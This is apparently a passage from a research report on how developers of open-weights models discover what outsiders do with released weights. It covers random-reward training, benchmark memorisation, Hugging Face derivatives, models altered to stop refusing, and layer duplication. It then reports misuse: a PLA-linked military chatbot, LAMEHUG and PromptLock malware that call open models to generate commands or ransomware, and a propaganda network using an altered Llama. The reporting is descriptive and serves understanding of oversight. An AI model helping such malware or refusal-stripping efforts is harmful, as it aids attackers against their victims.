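It is doubtful that this counts as discovering an ability. The first version of the paper suggested that the further training was bringing out useful reasoning learned in the original training, but the revised abstract says that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, describes an irrelevant prompt that, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt. That is almost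 as much as the gain from 300 rounds of random rewards, so the starting score of 49.4 percent probably understated the model's existing ability.

### Many attempts at the same problem

A single attempt per problem says little about what a model can do at its best. Pass@k, a measure that researchers first used for computer code, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate it, a tester has the model make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates

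$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are right, pass@1 is 0.2, the ordinary success rate. For $k=5$, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is $1-56/252$, or about 0.78. A test's score is the average over its problems.

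One model can score higher than another at $k=1$, with a single attempt per problem, and lower when $k$ is large. For example, on a test with two problems, model A might solve each in 10 percent of attempts, while model B solves one in 80 percent of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, A scores 10 percent on average and B scores 40. With 50 attempts, A scores over 99 percent, while B cannot score above 50.

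*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the score for 256 attempts.

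Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made the model better at choosing among solutions it could already write, but also made it lose some of the rarer ones. By this account, the ability was already latent in the original weights, and a user with an answer checker could have got the same solutions from them by sampling enough times.

Lucky guesses are a problem for this argument. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit a given answer within 1,024 tries about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 24 of the untrained model's 25 hardest solved problems had at least one properly reasoned solution. On AIME 2024 the figure was 5 out of 6, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small. The results for computer code showed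 the same pattern and are more convincing, since a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

The finding doesn't carry over to s1 and LIMO. Yue and colleagues also tested a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's solutions. It beat the original Qwen model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned something new from R1. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for its distilled models, and it isn't clear whether 1,000 could do the same on a smaller scale. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the unaltered model up to 64 attempts and took its most common answer, which scored lower than s1. But this method discards correct answers that turn up only once or twice, so a pass@k comparison would be fairer.

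The result for reinforcement learning is also unsettled. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view for training that follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. Yue and colleagues noted that they had tested only current methods, and they left open whether larger-scale training could get past the limit.

### Memorised test questions

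MATH-500 and AIME 2024 were both public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so their questions and answers may have been in its training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) checked this by giving models the first 60 percent of each question and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8 percent. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out, neither model reproduced the rest of any question.

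The model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60 percent of each. It probably could not have done so this often unless its training data included the questions.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the random-reward experiment on problems that could not have leaked, using a program that generated long arithmetic expressions from random numbers. Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers ruined its performance. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 mainly because the training led the model to retrieve memorised answers.

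They also found that much of the apparent gain came from format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored far higher on MATH-500 without the official chat template, the standard text that a program wraps around each question. Reinforcement learning mostly raised the score to the level the model had already reached without the template.

The evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised many questions is very strong, but the evidence that memorisation explains the effect of random rewards is weaker. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in ways other than being new to the model, and a habit such as writing out code might help with one and not the other. The experiment therefore can't "rule out" Qwen's general strength in mathematics as the cause, although Wu and colleagues say it does.

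It is also unclear how much memorization inflated the results of s1 and LIMO, which used a larger model than the ones in Wu's main tests. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with test questions, but this could not remove questions that Alibaba's own data may have contained. Ye and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by testing their model on recent Chinese exams. Its score on problems from the 2024 national high-school competition rose from 27.3 to 75.4 percent, although none of its training examples were in Chinese. A gain that large is unlikely to come mostly from memorization.

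*Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025) disputes the explanation based on clipping. It argues that a stronger model writes fewer wrong solutions, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) favors memory as the explanation and describes how the training activates "memorization shortcuts".

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues tested these explanations on OLMo2, whose makers released copies from many stages of its training. They compared a copy from the end of the main training with one from slightly later, after a little additional training on selected material. Both learned from the same stored solutions with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With solutions written by the earlier copy, that copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. With solutions written by the later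 copy, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively.

Since both copies saw the same mistakes and the same rewards, the difference must lie in the learner. The test problems were also newly generated, so the model could not simply recall the answers. (It may have practised very similar ones, as the selected material included data aimed at particular tasks.)

In the paper, the best of 16 runs trained with only random rewards took the later copy from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, but gains across those runs averaged 4.5 points. Random rewards change the model differently in each run, and anyone who wanted to pick out the good run would need the correct answers.

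Another of their results matters more for judging released weights, because it shows that models with the same test score can respond very differently to further training. Two copies of OLMo2 both scored 3.5 percent on generated arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent.

*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes the dispute over random rewards as unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and settings. *Same Answer, New Box*, from the same month, examines how much of the improvement outside the trained subject is only a change in how the model presents its answers.

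On current evidence, the random-reward gains on MATH-500 probably reflect a mix of memorization, better formatting and heavier use of existing habits, with little new ability. The main evidence for a real latent ability is LIMO's comparison with Qwen1.5 and what models can solve in many attempts before further training.

### What Alibaba could have known

Counting from September 2024, the discovery lags were:

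| Finding | First public record | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples nearly double the AIME score (s1) | January 2025 | about 4 months |
| 817 examples have a similar effect (LIMO) | February 2025 | about 5 months |
| Untrained models catch up when allowed many attempts | April 2025 | about 7 months |
| Random rewards raise the MATH-500 score | by 1 June 2025 | under 9 months |
| The models can complete test questions from memory | July 2025 | about 10 months |

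Shao and colleagues posted their paper on 12 June, but a blog post about it, also called *Spurious Rewards* (2025), is dated 1 June. None of these papers records when Alibaba learned of the results, so the reporting lags are unknown. They were probably short, because the papers were free to read, several came with code, and Qwen had become the usual starting point for this kind of research.

Alibaba could not have run the s1 or LIMO experiments as published when it released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, because the Gemini and DeepSeek models that generated many of the solutions came out later. It could have paid mathematicians to write a few hundred long solutions, but hardly anyone at the time expected so few to be enough.

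Alibaba also released a reasoning model of its own, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, two months before s1. It scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2024 in both groups' comparisons, the same as s1 without forced longer answers. Alibaba did not disclose how it made the model, but it plainly knew by then that a model with 32 billion parameters could reach this level, though it may not have known how cheaply outsiders could get there.

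Alibaba had everything it needed to make the other discoveries itself. It could have run its models without the chat template, tried odd prompts, or sampled a thousand answers to each problem. It could also have trained a model with random rewards, since DeepSeek had described GRPO in early 2024, though nobody had much reason to try. Alibaba also had the training data and could have searched it for test questions. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, the Qwen2.5-Math report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and test problems in the MATH collection are so similar.

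Alibaba could not have learned any of this by watching users. The researchers downloaded the weights and ran the experiments on their own or their universities' machines, so none of their prompts reached the company.

Other companies did receive some of the project's data. Muennighoff and colleagues sent their 59,029 questions to Gemini, so Google's servers handled the questions and reasoning that went into s1. They also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, to grade Qwen2.5's attempts at most of the questions, so the service running Claude handled tens of thousands of Qwen2.5's answers. Neither set of requests would have shown what happened after the fine-tuning.

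If Alibaba had hosted the models itself, it might have discovered the irrelevant prompt's effect from its logs, since anyone comparing answers could have noticed that the prompt worked better than the default. Logs of repeated sampling would have been harder to interpret. They would have shown the same question asked a thousand times with different answers, and Alibaba would have needed the answer key to notice that a few were right.

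## Derivatives and leaderboards on Hugging Face as a record of discovery

Most people who alter a model never write a paper about it, but many upload the result to Hugging Face. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, counted 2.56 million models there in February 2026. The site also publishes download counts and discussion pages, and for about two years it ran a well-known ranking of language models. Developers of open-weights models have no better public record of what people make from their weights. The site shows fairly well which models exist and which are popular, but much less well what they can do.

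### What a download count measures

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's weekly download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, since automatic programs or the models' makers could account for most of those downloads. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million, account for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6 percent of the total. The exclusion makes little difference to a study of popularity, but it matters more to anyone looking for discoveries, because an unusual ability could most easily go unnoticed among the million models removed.

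The logs count each user at most once per model per day, so someone who downloads a model every day in June counts 30 times. Programs download models too. vLLM, a popular inference program, downloads OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses, during its automated tests. To reduce this effect, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, which also excludes genuine use of older models.

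A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* states that downloads do not directly measure deployments, API requests or revenue, and treats the counts as a rough guide to attention and reuse.

A developer that watches only its own download page will also miss downloads of copies that other people have repackaged. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that converts other developers' models for personal computers, had 16.4 percent of downloads, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek and 4.6 percent for Alibaba's Qwen account. Longpre and colleagues can credit these downloads to the original model, but only if the uploader names it.

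Wang and colleagues looked instead for models that reach the public through Spaces, the demonstrations and small web applications that people host on Hugging Face. They found 667,817 links between models and Spaces. Even if every link went to a different model, only 26 percent of the models would be linked to a Space, and the true share is much smaller because a limited set of models has most of the links. They also found that a model can have many derivatives but rarely appear in an application, or the reverse.

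Models with clear labels for their task, software and licence were more likely to appear in Spaces. Good labels may help people find a model, or makers who label carefully may also produce better models. A link from a Space to a model also proves little about the model's ability. Makers often build Spaces to show off their own models, so Wang and colleagues separately identified links made by other people, which are better evidence that somebody found the model useful. They could not see applications that companies run privately, or Spaces whose makers did not list the models they use.

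Developers can learn a lot from a model's discussion page about why people fail to get the model working, but people apparently don't often use these pages to report new abilities. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, classified 662 threads about 38 widely discussed models, allowing more than one topic per thread. They recorded 137 mentions of access and licensing, 121 of trouble running the model, 72 of how well it performed its core tasks and only seven of reasoning ability. The study covered only models with at least 50 threads, which excludes almost every little-known derivative.

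### Tracing a derivative to its parent

An uploader can name a model's parent in its metadata, a set of labels that programs can read. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected these labels for 1.86 million models and used them to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 known descendants in a tree of five generations. Its 18 direct children were 5 fine-tuned models and 13 compressed copies, and only two of the fine-tuned models had children of their own.

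The trees can help date a discovery because they show when each derivative appeared. Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that same date, so earlier creation dates are lost. The trees reveal less about what the derivatives can do. About two-thirds of the models had a model card, the page on which a maker describes a model, and half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words. Cards further down the trees also tended to be shorter and rely more on templates.

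Laufer and colleagues compared the wording of models' labels and cards, a measure they call genetic similarity, and found that fine-tuned siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. This measure reflects how people describe models, so two siblings with nearly identical cards could still differ greatly in what they can do.

Most models have no declared parent. Wang and colleagues found 741,419 links between models and their declared parents. Because a merged model has several parents and so several links, at most 29 percent of the 2.56 million models have a declared parent. Some of the others are original models, but it is impossible to tell from the count how many are derivatives whose makers left the field blank.

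Comparing weights can identify some derivatives. Models that companies train separately usually start from different random numbers, so their corresponding weights would not be expected to match. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to those of the original model. A test can subtract one model's weights from the other's, layer by layer, and check whether the differences are much smaller than those between unrelated models.

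This does not show which model came first, because the distance between two models is the same in either direction. Upload dates help, and Laufer and colleagues cite earlier research finding that models higher up a family tree tend to have larger weights overall. A developer looking only for its own model's descendants has far less work to do than someone mapping every family on the site. It needs one comparison per upload, and can quickly rule out most uploads because their layers have different sizes.

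Merging makes ancestry harder to trace. Averaging the weights of two models produces a model partway between them, and merges of merges may have dozens of ancestors. When an uploader lists several parents, *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits only the first. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their similarity analysis so that every model would have a single parent. Both choices simplify the analysis but omit part of the ancestry.

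Comparing weights may not reveal distillation, because the new model learns from another model's answers and need not contain any of its weights. For DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the comparison would correctly identify Alibaba's model as the parent but miss R1, which supplied the training answers. Only the maker's description or telltale patterns in the model's writing could reveal R1's influence.

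Uploaders who ignore a parent model's licence also have a reason not to name the parent. Laufer and colleagues found that licences drift from restrictive to permissive down the family trees, sometimes in conflict with the original model's terms.

### Models altered to stop refusing

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models that people had altered to stop them refusing requests. It found 3,471 originals from January 2024 to early March 2026, 8,164 compressed copies (about 2.4 per original), and 547 merges. These figures count pages rather than distinct sets of weights. The search relied largely on telltale words and on accounts already known for such models, so it probably missed models that people altered quietly. Of the 12,360 entries, which included some datasets, 777 had no identifiable original model.

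Other Hugging Face accounts hold many of the copies, as do separate registries such as Ollama, which distributes models to run on personal computers, so removing the original leaves the copies available. One account with 936 of the compressed copies has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. A developer searching the site today would find fewer altered versions of its model, but people who had downloaded the missing ones could still use them.

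### Good fine-tuned models that few people download

A derivative may be public, correctly labelled and very good without anyone noticing. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested whether this happens. They gave over 2,000 models descended from Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B 2,500 questions each, drawn at random from a collection of tests in knowledge, common sense, programming and mathematics. Models descended from the same base cost about the same to run, so users would save little by choosing a worse one.

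They call a model a hidden gem if it meets three conditions. It must be outside the top 1 percent of its family by downloads and inside the top 1 percent by score, and it must beat every model in the most downloaded 1 percent. All four families contained such models. The scores below are percentages, and a different model may hold the best score in each column:

| Family | Popular model, all tests | Best gem, all tests | Popular model, GSM8K | Best gem, GSM8K |
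|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.6 | 73.2 | 83.5 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 | 69.6 | 40.6 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 74.7 | 83.2 | 96.0 |

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that somebody had fine-tuned for mathematics came within a point of the popular 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the Mistral family, the best little-known derivative nearly doubled the popular model's score.

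The gains across all tests vary much more in how convincing they are. When a model answers 78.3 percent of 2,500 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.783 \times 0.217}{2500}} \approx 0.008,$$

or about 0.8 points, the same as the gem's lead in the Qwen 7B family. Every model answered the same questions, which makes comparisons more precise than this figure suggests, but choosing the highest of several hundred scores favours lucky models. The lead of 14 points in the Mistral family is far too large for luck to explain, and the 3.4 points for Llama are also hard to explain that way.

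A second doubt concerns the mathematics scores. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model that scores 96 percent may have trained on the test questions or close copies of them. Testing the model on new problems of the same kind would help settle this, as it did when Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5.

Kahana and colleagues conclude that users have not found the best models. Over 90 percent of the gems had no documentation of the ability they excelled at, and the gems did not cluster around the popular models in the family tree. Some makers may not have known that their model had this ability, in which case it was still latent when the researchers tested for it.

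Their results show that downloads are a poor guide to test scores, but it is less clear that users are choosing badly. A company may reasonably prefer an official release to an unknown person's upload that scores one point higher, especially if it cares about languages or reliability that the tests don't cover. The official releases probably also benefit from being the first models people see. In the Qwen 3B family, the two official versions had over 80 percent of downloads.

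Kahana and colleagues' figure for how concentrated downloads are across the whole site looks wrong, though. They report that 0.0015 percent of models receive 95 percent of downloads, which would be about 30 models out of two million. In the logs that Longpre and colleagues studied, the 2,875 models that ever reached the weekly top 200 had just under half of all downloads. Kahana and colleagues may have written a fraction as a percentage, since a fraction of 0.0015 is 0.15 percent, or about 3,000 models.

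A developer could search for gems among its own model's descendants. Testing a family of 500 models on 2,500 questions each takes 1.25 million answers. Kahana and colleagues reduced this to 25,000, or 50 per model on average, with a modified form of a method called sequential halving:

1. Every model answers the same small set of questions.
2. The program keeps the 100 best models and drops the rest, since many uploads are so poor that a few questions expose them. (Ordinary sequential halving drops only half.)
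3. The remaining models all answer a larger set of questions, and the program drops the weaker half.
4. It repeats the third step until one model remains.

Every model gets the same questions because a weak model could look strong on an easier set. Across the four families, the average true rank of the model this method chose over 100 trials was between 1.6 and 3.6. With the same number of answers, the models chosen by ordinary sequential halving had average true ranks between 7.7 and 41.0.

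Alibaba or Meta could easily afford such a search every month, but it would find only models that people had uploaded and abilities for which a test exists.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

For a time, Hugging Face did much of this testing itself. Anyone could submit an open-weights language model to its Open LLM Leaderboard, and Hugging Face ran the same tests on every entry. According to Clémentine Fourrier, who leads its evaluation work, the company evaluated 11,000 models over two years. These were a small fraction of the models on the site, and a model was tested only if someone submitted it.

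By mid-2024 the best models were approaching human scores on the original tests, and Hugging Face replaced those tests with more difficult ones that it hoped would be harder to game. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places. Alibaba's recently released Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first in the new ranking. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* preserves the earlier results, and most of its files were last updated in June and July 2024.

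The 59-place shifts suggest that the original ranking depended heavily on the choice of tests. Some of the models that fell may have been trained on the old questions, while others may have been worse at the skills the new tests measured. A developer relying on either ranking could easily have missed a derivative with an unusual strength, because both ranked models by their average score on six tests.

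### Repeating layers in Qwen2

In mid-2024, a model called RYS-XLarge took first place on the new leaderboard. David Noel Ng had built it without doing any training, by taking a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and having it run seven of its 80 layers twice. The full explanation came about 20 months later, on 9 March 2026, when *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) described how the search for those layers had worked.

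A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which receives a list of numbers, adds adjustments to it and passes it to the next. Ng's idea came partly from Goliath-120b, a derivative that a user called Alpindale had uploaded in November 2023. It alternated blocks of layers from two fine-tuned Llama 2 models, and in several places it fed a later layer's output into an earlier one. The layers had never received such input during training, yet the model still worked. Ng guessed that the middle layers share an internal format and that running some of them again might improve a model's reasoning.

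To test this, Ng tried repeating every possible block of neighbouring layers in Qwen2-72B. The best version runs layers 0 to 51, then returns to layer 45 and continues to layer 79, so layers 45 to 51 run twice. An 80-layer model has $80 \times 81/2 = 3{,}240$ such blocks, so each test had to be quick. Ng asked the model to answer hard arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of an 11-digit number, without writing out any steps, and to predict how strongly people would feel various emotions in a described situation. The answers were only a few tokens long, and the search took days on two consumer graphics cards.

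The repeated layers raised the model's average leaderboard score by 2.61 percent, to 44.75. Ng lists gains of 17.72 percent on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, and 8.16 percent on hard competition mathematics. He also lists a loss of 2.05 percent on IFEval, which tests following instructions. These must be relative changes, since changes in points would not average to 2.61. If so, the average rose by about 1.1 points, MuSR by 3.6 and mathematics by 2.9.

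The gain is small, but tuning to the test probably doesn't explain it. Ng did not use any of the leaderboard's tests in the search, and compared the result with the same fine-tuned model without the extra layers. Anything the parent model had memorised should have helped both versions about equally.

Other users then fine-tuned RYS-XLarge, and by early 2026 its descendants held the top four places on the leaderboard, the highest with an average of 52.08. Ng takes their success as support for repeating layers. However, fine-tuning added 7.3 points, more than six times what the repeated layers had added, and people may have started from RYS-XLarge mainly because it was in first place. Nobody knows how well the same fine-tuning would have worked on the version without repeated layers.

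More broadly, Ng proposes that the middle layers form circuits, groups of layers that carry out a complete piece of reasoning only when they run together. Ng's evidence is that repeating a single layer of Qwen2-72B almost always made the model worse. Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (March 2026), extended the search to Qwen3.5-27B and found that repeating blocks of middle layers helped there too. But repeating layer 33 alone gave most of the gain on the emotion test, which fits the circuit explanation less well.

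The follow-up also shows how much a small test can exaggerate a gain. The search used 16 questions of each kind, and the best arrangement raised the two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by a combined 0.24. When Ng retested 397 arrangements on 120 mathematics questions and 139 emotional situations, the best combined gain was 0.13. Selection probably accounts for much of the difference, although the larger sets also contained a different mix of questions.

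By then, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) had reported in *Layer Duplication in LLMs* that repeating a model's first layers once or twice often helped. Ng had found that repeating the very first layers of Qwen2-72B made it worse at mathematics. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Eyal and colleagues repeated only the attention part of each layer and tested the models on different tasks.

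The discovery came within a few months of Qwen2-72B's release, since the model was still new when the revised leaderboard opened. Alibaba could see the score as soon as Hugging Face published it, and anyone who examined the uploaded model could see that it had 87 layers and that its short description mentioned layer duplication. For most of the next two years, though, outsiders had neither Ng's account of how to choose the layers nor the evidence that only certain blocks helped. Ng had intended to write a scientific paper but eventually found blogging more fun.

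Alibaba could have run the same search before releasing Qwen2, as it had far more computing power than two consumer graphics cards. But it had little reason to, because running layers in an order the model had never trained on seemed likely to break it. Prompt logs would not have helped, since they would have shown only somewhat better answers.

### Models tuned to the test and the end of the leaderboard

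Ng gradually lost interest in the leaderboard as it became clear that some people were training models on the test questions. The questions were public, so anyone could fine-tune a model on them and raise its score without making it better at anything else. Someone who merged or fine-tuned a contaminated model would also pass on some of what it had memorised, perhaps without knowing it.

Asking a model to complete the test questions, as Wu and colleagues did with Qwen2.5, can reveal memorisation, but it misses models trained on reworded questions. Checking the training data would be more reliable, but fewer developers now allow it. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data received 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025.

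The leaderboard closed in March 2025, when a user called burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that it was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several community rankings instead. Hugging Face has since introduced Community Evals, which Dominguez describes in *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* as a way for each test to have its own leaderboard. The system gathers results automatically from model pages and could cover many more tests than the six on the old leaderboard, but a model without a reported score would presumably not appear. That would exclude most of the hidden gems that Kahana and colleagues found, unless somebody tested them first.

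## A military chatbot and malware that outsiders brought to light

Armies, spies and criminals have little reason to upload their work to Hugging Face, so developers mostly hear about it from outsiders. Chinese researchers published a paper about turning Meta's Llama into a military chatbot, but there is no sign that Meta noticed before a reporter asked about it.

### ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, described ChatBIT, a chatbot that answers questions about military matters. Three of the six researchers worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). They wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence from public material, and existing language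 models invented too many facts for this work. The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned Llama 13B on them.

As evidence, they compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that other researchers had made from the same Llama model. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, which all compare the wording of a model's answer with that of a reference answer. ROUGE-1, for example, can measure the share of the reference answer's words that also appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "the laboratory studies drones" and the model writes "the laboratory never studies drones", the score is perfect. Fine-tuning on military dialogues teaches a model their vocabulary and style, so higher scores do not by themselves show that ChatBIT gets more facts right.

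*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports two sample answers from the paper. In one, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. In the other, ChatBIT explained a concept used in judging weapons more fully. ChatBIT's makers chose both examples, and Cheung's conclusion that adapted Llama models are improving China's defence capabilities is more than this evidence supports.

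The best-known claim about ChatBIT became stronger as it was repeated. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung's analysis shows that the 90% figure describes Vicuna. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* then applied it to ChatBIT itself. The figure was slightly wrong even for Vicuna, whose makers had compared their model with the ChatGPT of early 2023 and used GPT-4 only as the judge.

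Meta described the first Llama models in February 2023, the ChatBIT paper came out in June 2024, and Reuters published its report on 1 November 2024. That makes the discovery lag about 16 months. The reporting lag was about five months, because Meta's reply to Reuters is the first known sign that it was aware of ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2, but they date it to February 2023 and the paper's abstract has "LLaMA-13B", so it was almost certainly the original Llama. (Llama 2 came out in July 2023, which would shorten the discovery lag to 11 months.)

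Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta's terms forbade military use, but Pomfret and Pang point out that the company had few ways to enforce them once the models were public. Within days Meta was promoting Llama for American national security work, and Fortune (2024) called the timing "slightly awkward".

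Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what 100,000 records could achieve when most models train on trillions of tokens. That comparison is a little off, because the records were for fine-tuning Llama after its original training. In the LIMO experiment, fine-tuning on 817 examples greatly improved Qwen2.5's mathematics scores. Pineau's doubt is more reasonable if the researchers hoped to teach Llama military facts it had never seen, since fine-tuning data can't bring out knowledge that isn't in the weights. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

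Meta could have learned of ChatBIT sooner by searching the literature. The Chinese abstract gives the name LLaMA-13B in Latin letters, so even a crude keyword search would have found it. Cheung lists several similar papers. Researchers at AVIC, a state aerospace company, used Llama 2 in simulated radar jamming and reported that it raised the score for their jamming strategies by 25 to 31 percent. A team at the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using the same model to control simulated forces, and police researchers studied using Llama to summarise reports and classify incidents. A few people who read Chinese could have kept Meta informed about such work, but they would have missed users who don't publish.

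### Malware that calls open models

Ordinary malware carries its instructions as finished code. In 2025, security researchers found two malware programs that instead sent written requests to an open-weights model and ran the code it returned.

On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. According to The Hacker News (2025), the emails came from compromised accounts and impersonated ministry officials. CERT-UA examined the attachment and published its findings a week later in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The LAMEHUG malware collected information and documents from infected computers, and it used a language model to turn plain-language descriptions of each task into commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated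 Commands* identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's programming model, and reports that the malware accessed it through Hugging Face's hosted interface.

In *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), SSSCIP, the parent agency of CERT-UA, links the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Russian special services control. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in an American catalogue of attack methods, calls the malware the first known to use AI directly in this way.

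LAMEHUG revealed very little about Qwen's abilities. Alibaba had released the model to write code, and turning a short description into a command is one of the easiest things it does. A programmer could have written the same commands in advance, and these accounts do not show that the model made the attack more effective. This new use of a known ability came to light about eight months after Alibaba released the weights in November 2024. There is no public record of when Alibaba heard about it.

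The requests went through a hosted interface, so someone other than the attackers could log them. Even so, the warning came from people who had received the emails. Each request on its own may have looked much like a system administrator's question.

On 26 August 2025, the Slovak security firm ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, meaning malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The program, PromptLock, used gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, as ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* noted. ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files people upload.

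PromptLock turned out to be a university experiment. Researchers at New York University (NYU) contacted the press to explain that they had uploaded their own prototype, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. By 2 September the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, had attributed it to them in its AI incident database, under the entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* reports that ESET claimed to have found the program "in the wild", but in iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware* the firm had already said, more cautiously, that it looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work rather than malware in use.

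The NYU team's paper shows more about what open models can do than LAMEHUG did. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that open models could write working ransomware components and carry an attack through its stages without human help. But the experiments started on a machine the attacker had already entered, so they did not test whether a model could break in. A person with the right skills could also have written such code without a model.

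The discovery lag for PromptLock was about three weeks. Before release, OpenAI had tried to find the worst that an altered gpt-oss could do, but it could not have seen PromptLock using the model, because the program reached its copy through Ollama, outside any service that OpenAI runs. ESET found the prototype only because its makers had uploaded it to a public scanning site. ESET could not have found it that way if a criminal had kept the program private until an attack.

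### A propaganda network and a jailbroken Kimi

A long-running Russian propaganda operation left more traces than either piece of malware. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the American security company Recorded Future, describes a network that created over 300 websites posing as news outlets, political parties and fact-checkers in less than nine months of 2025. The operators rewrote real news articles with a language model, which Recorded Future concluded was very likely an altered version of Llama 3 running on the operators' own servers.

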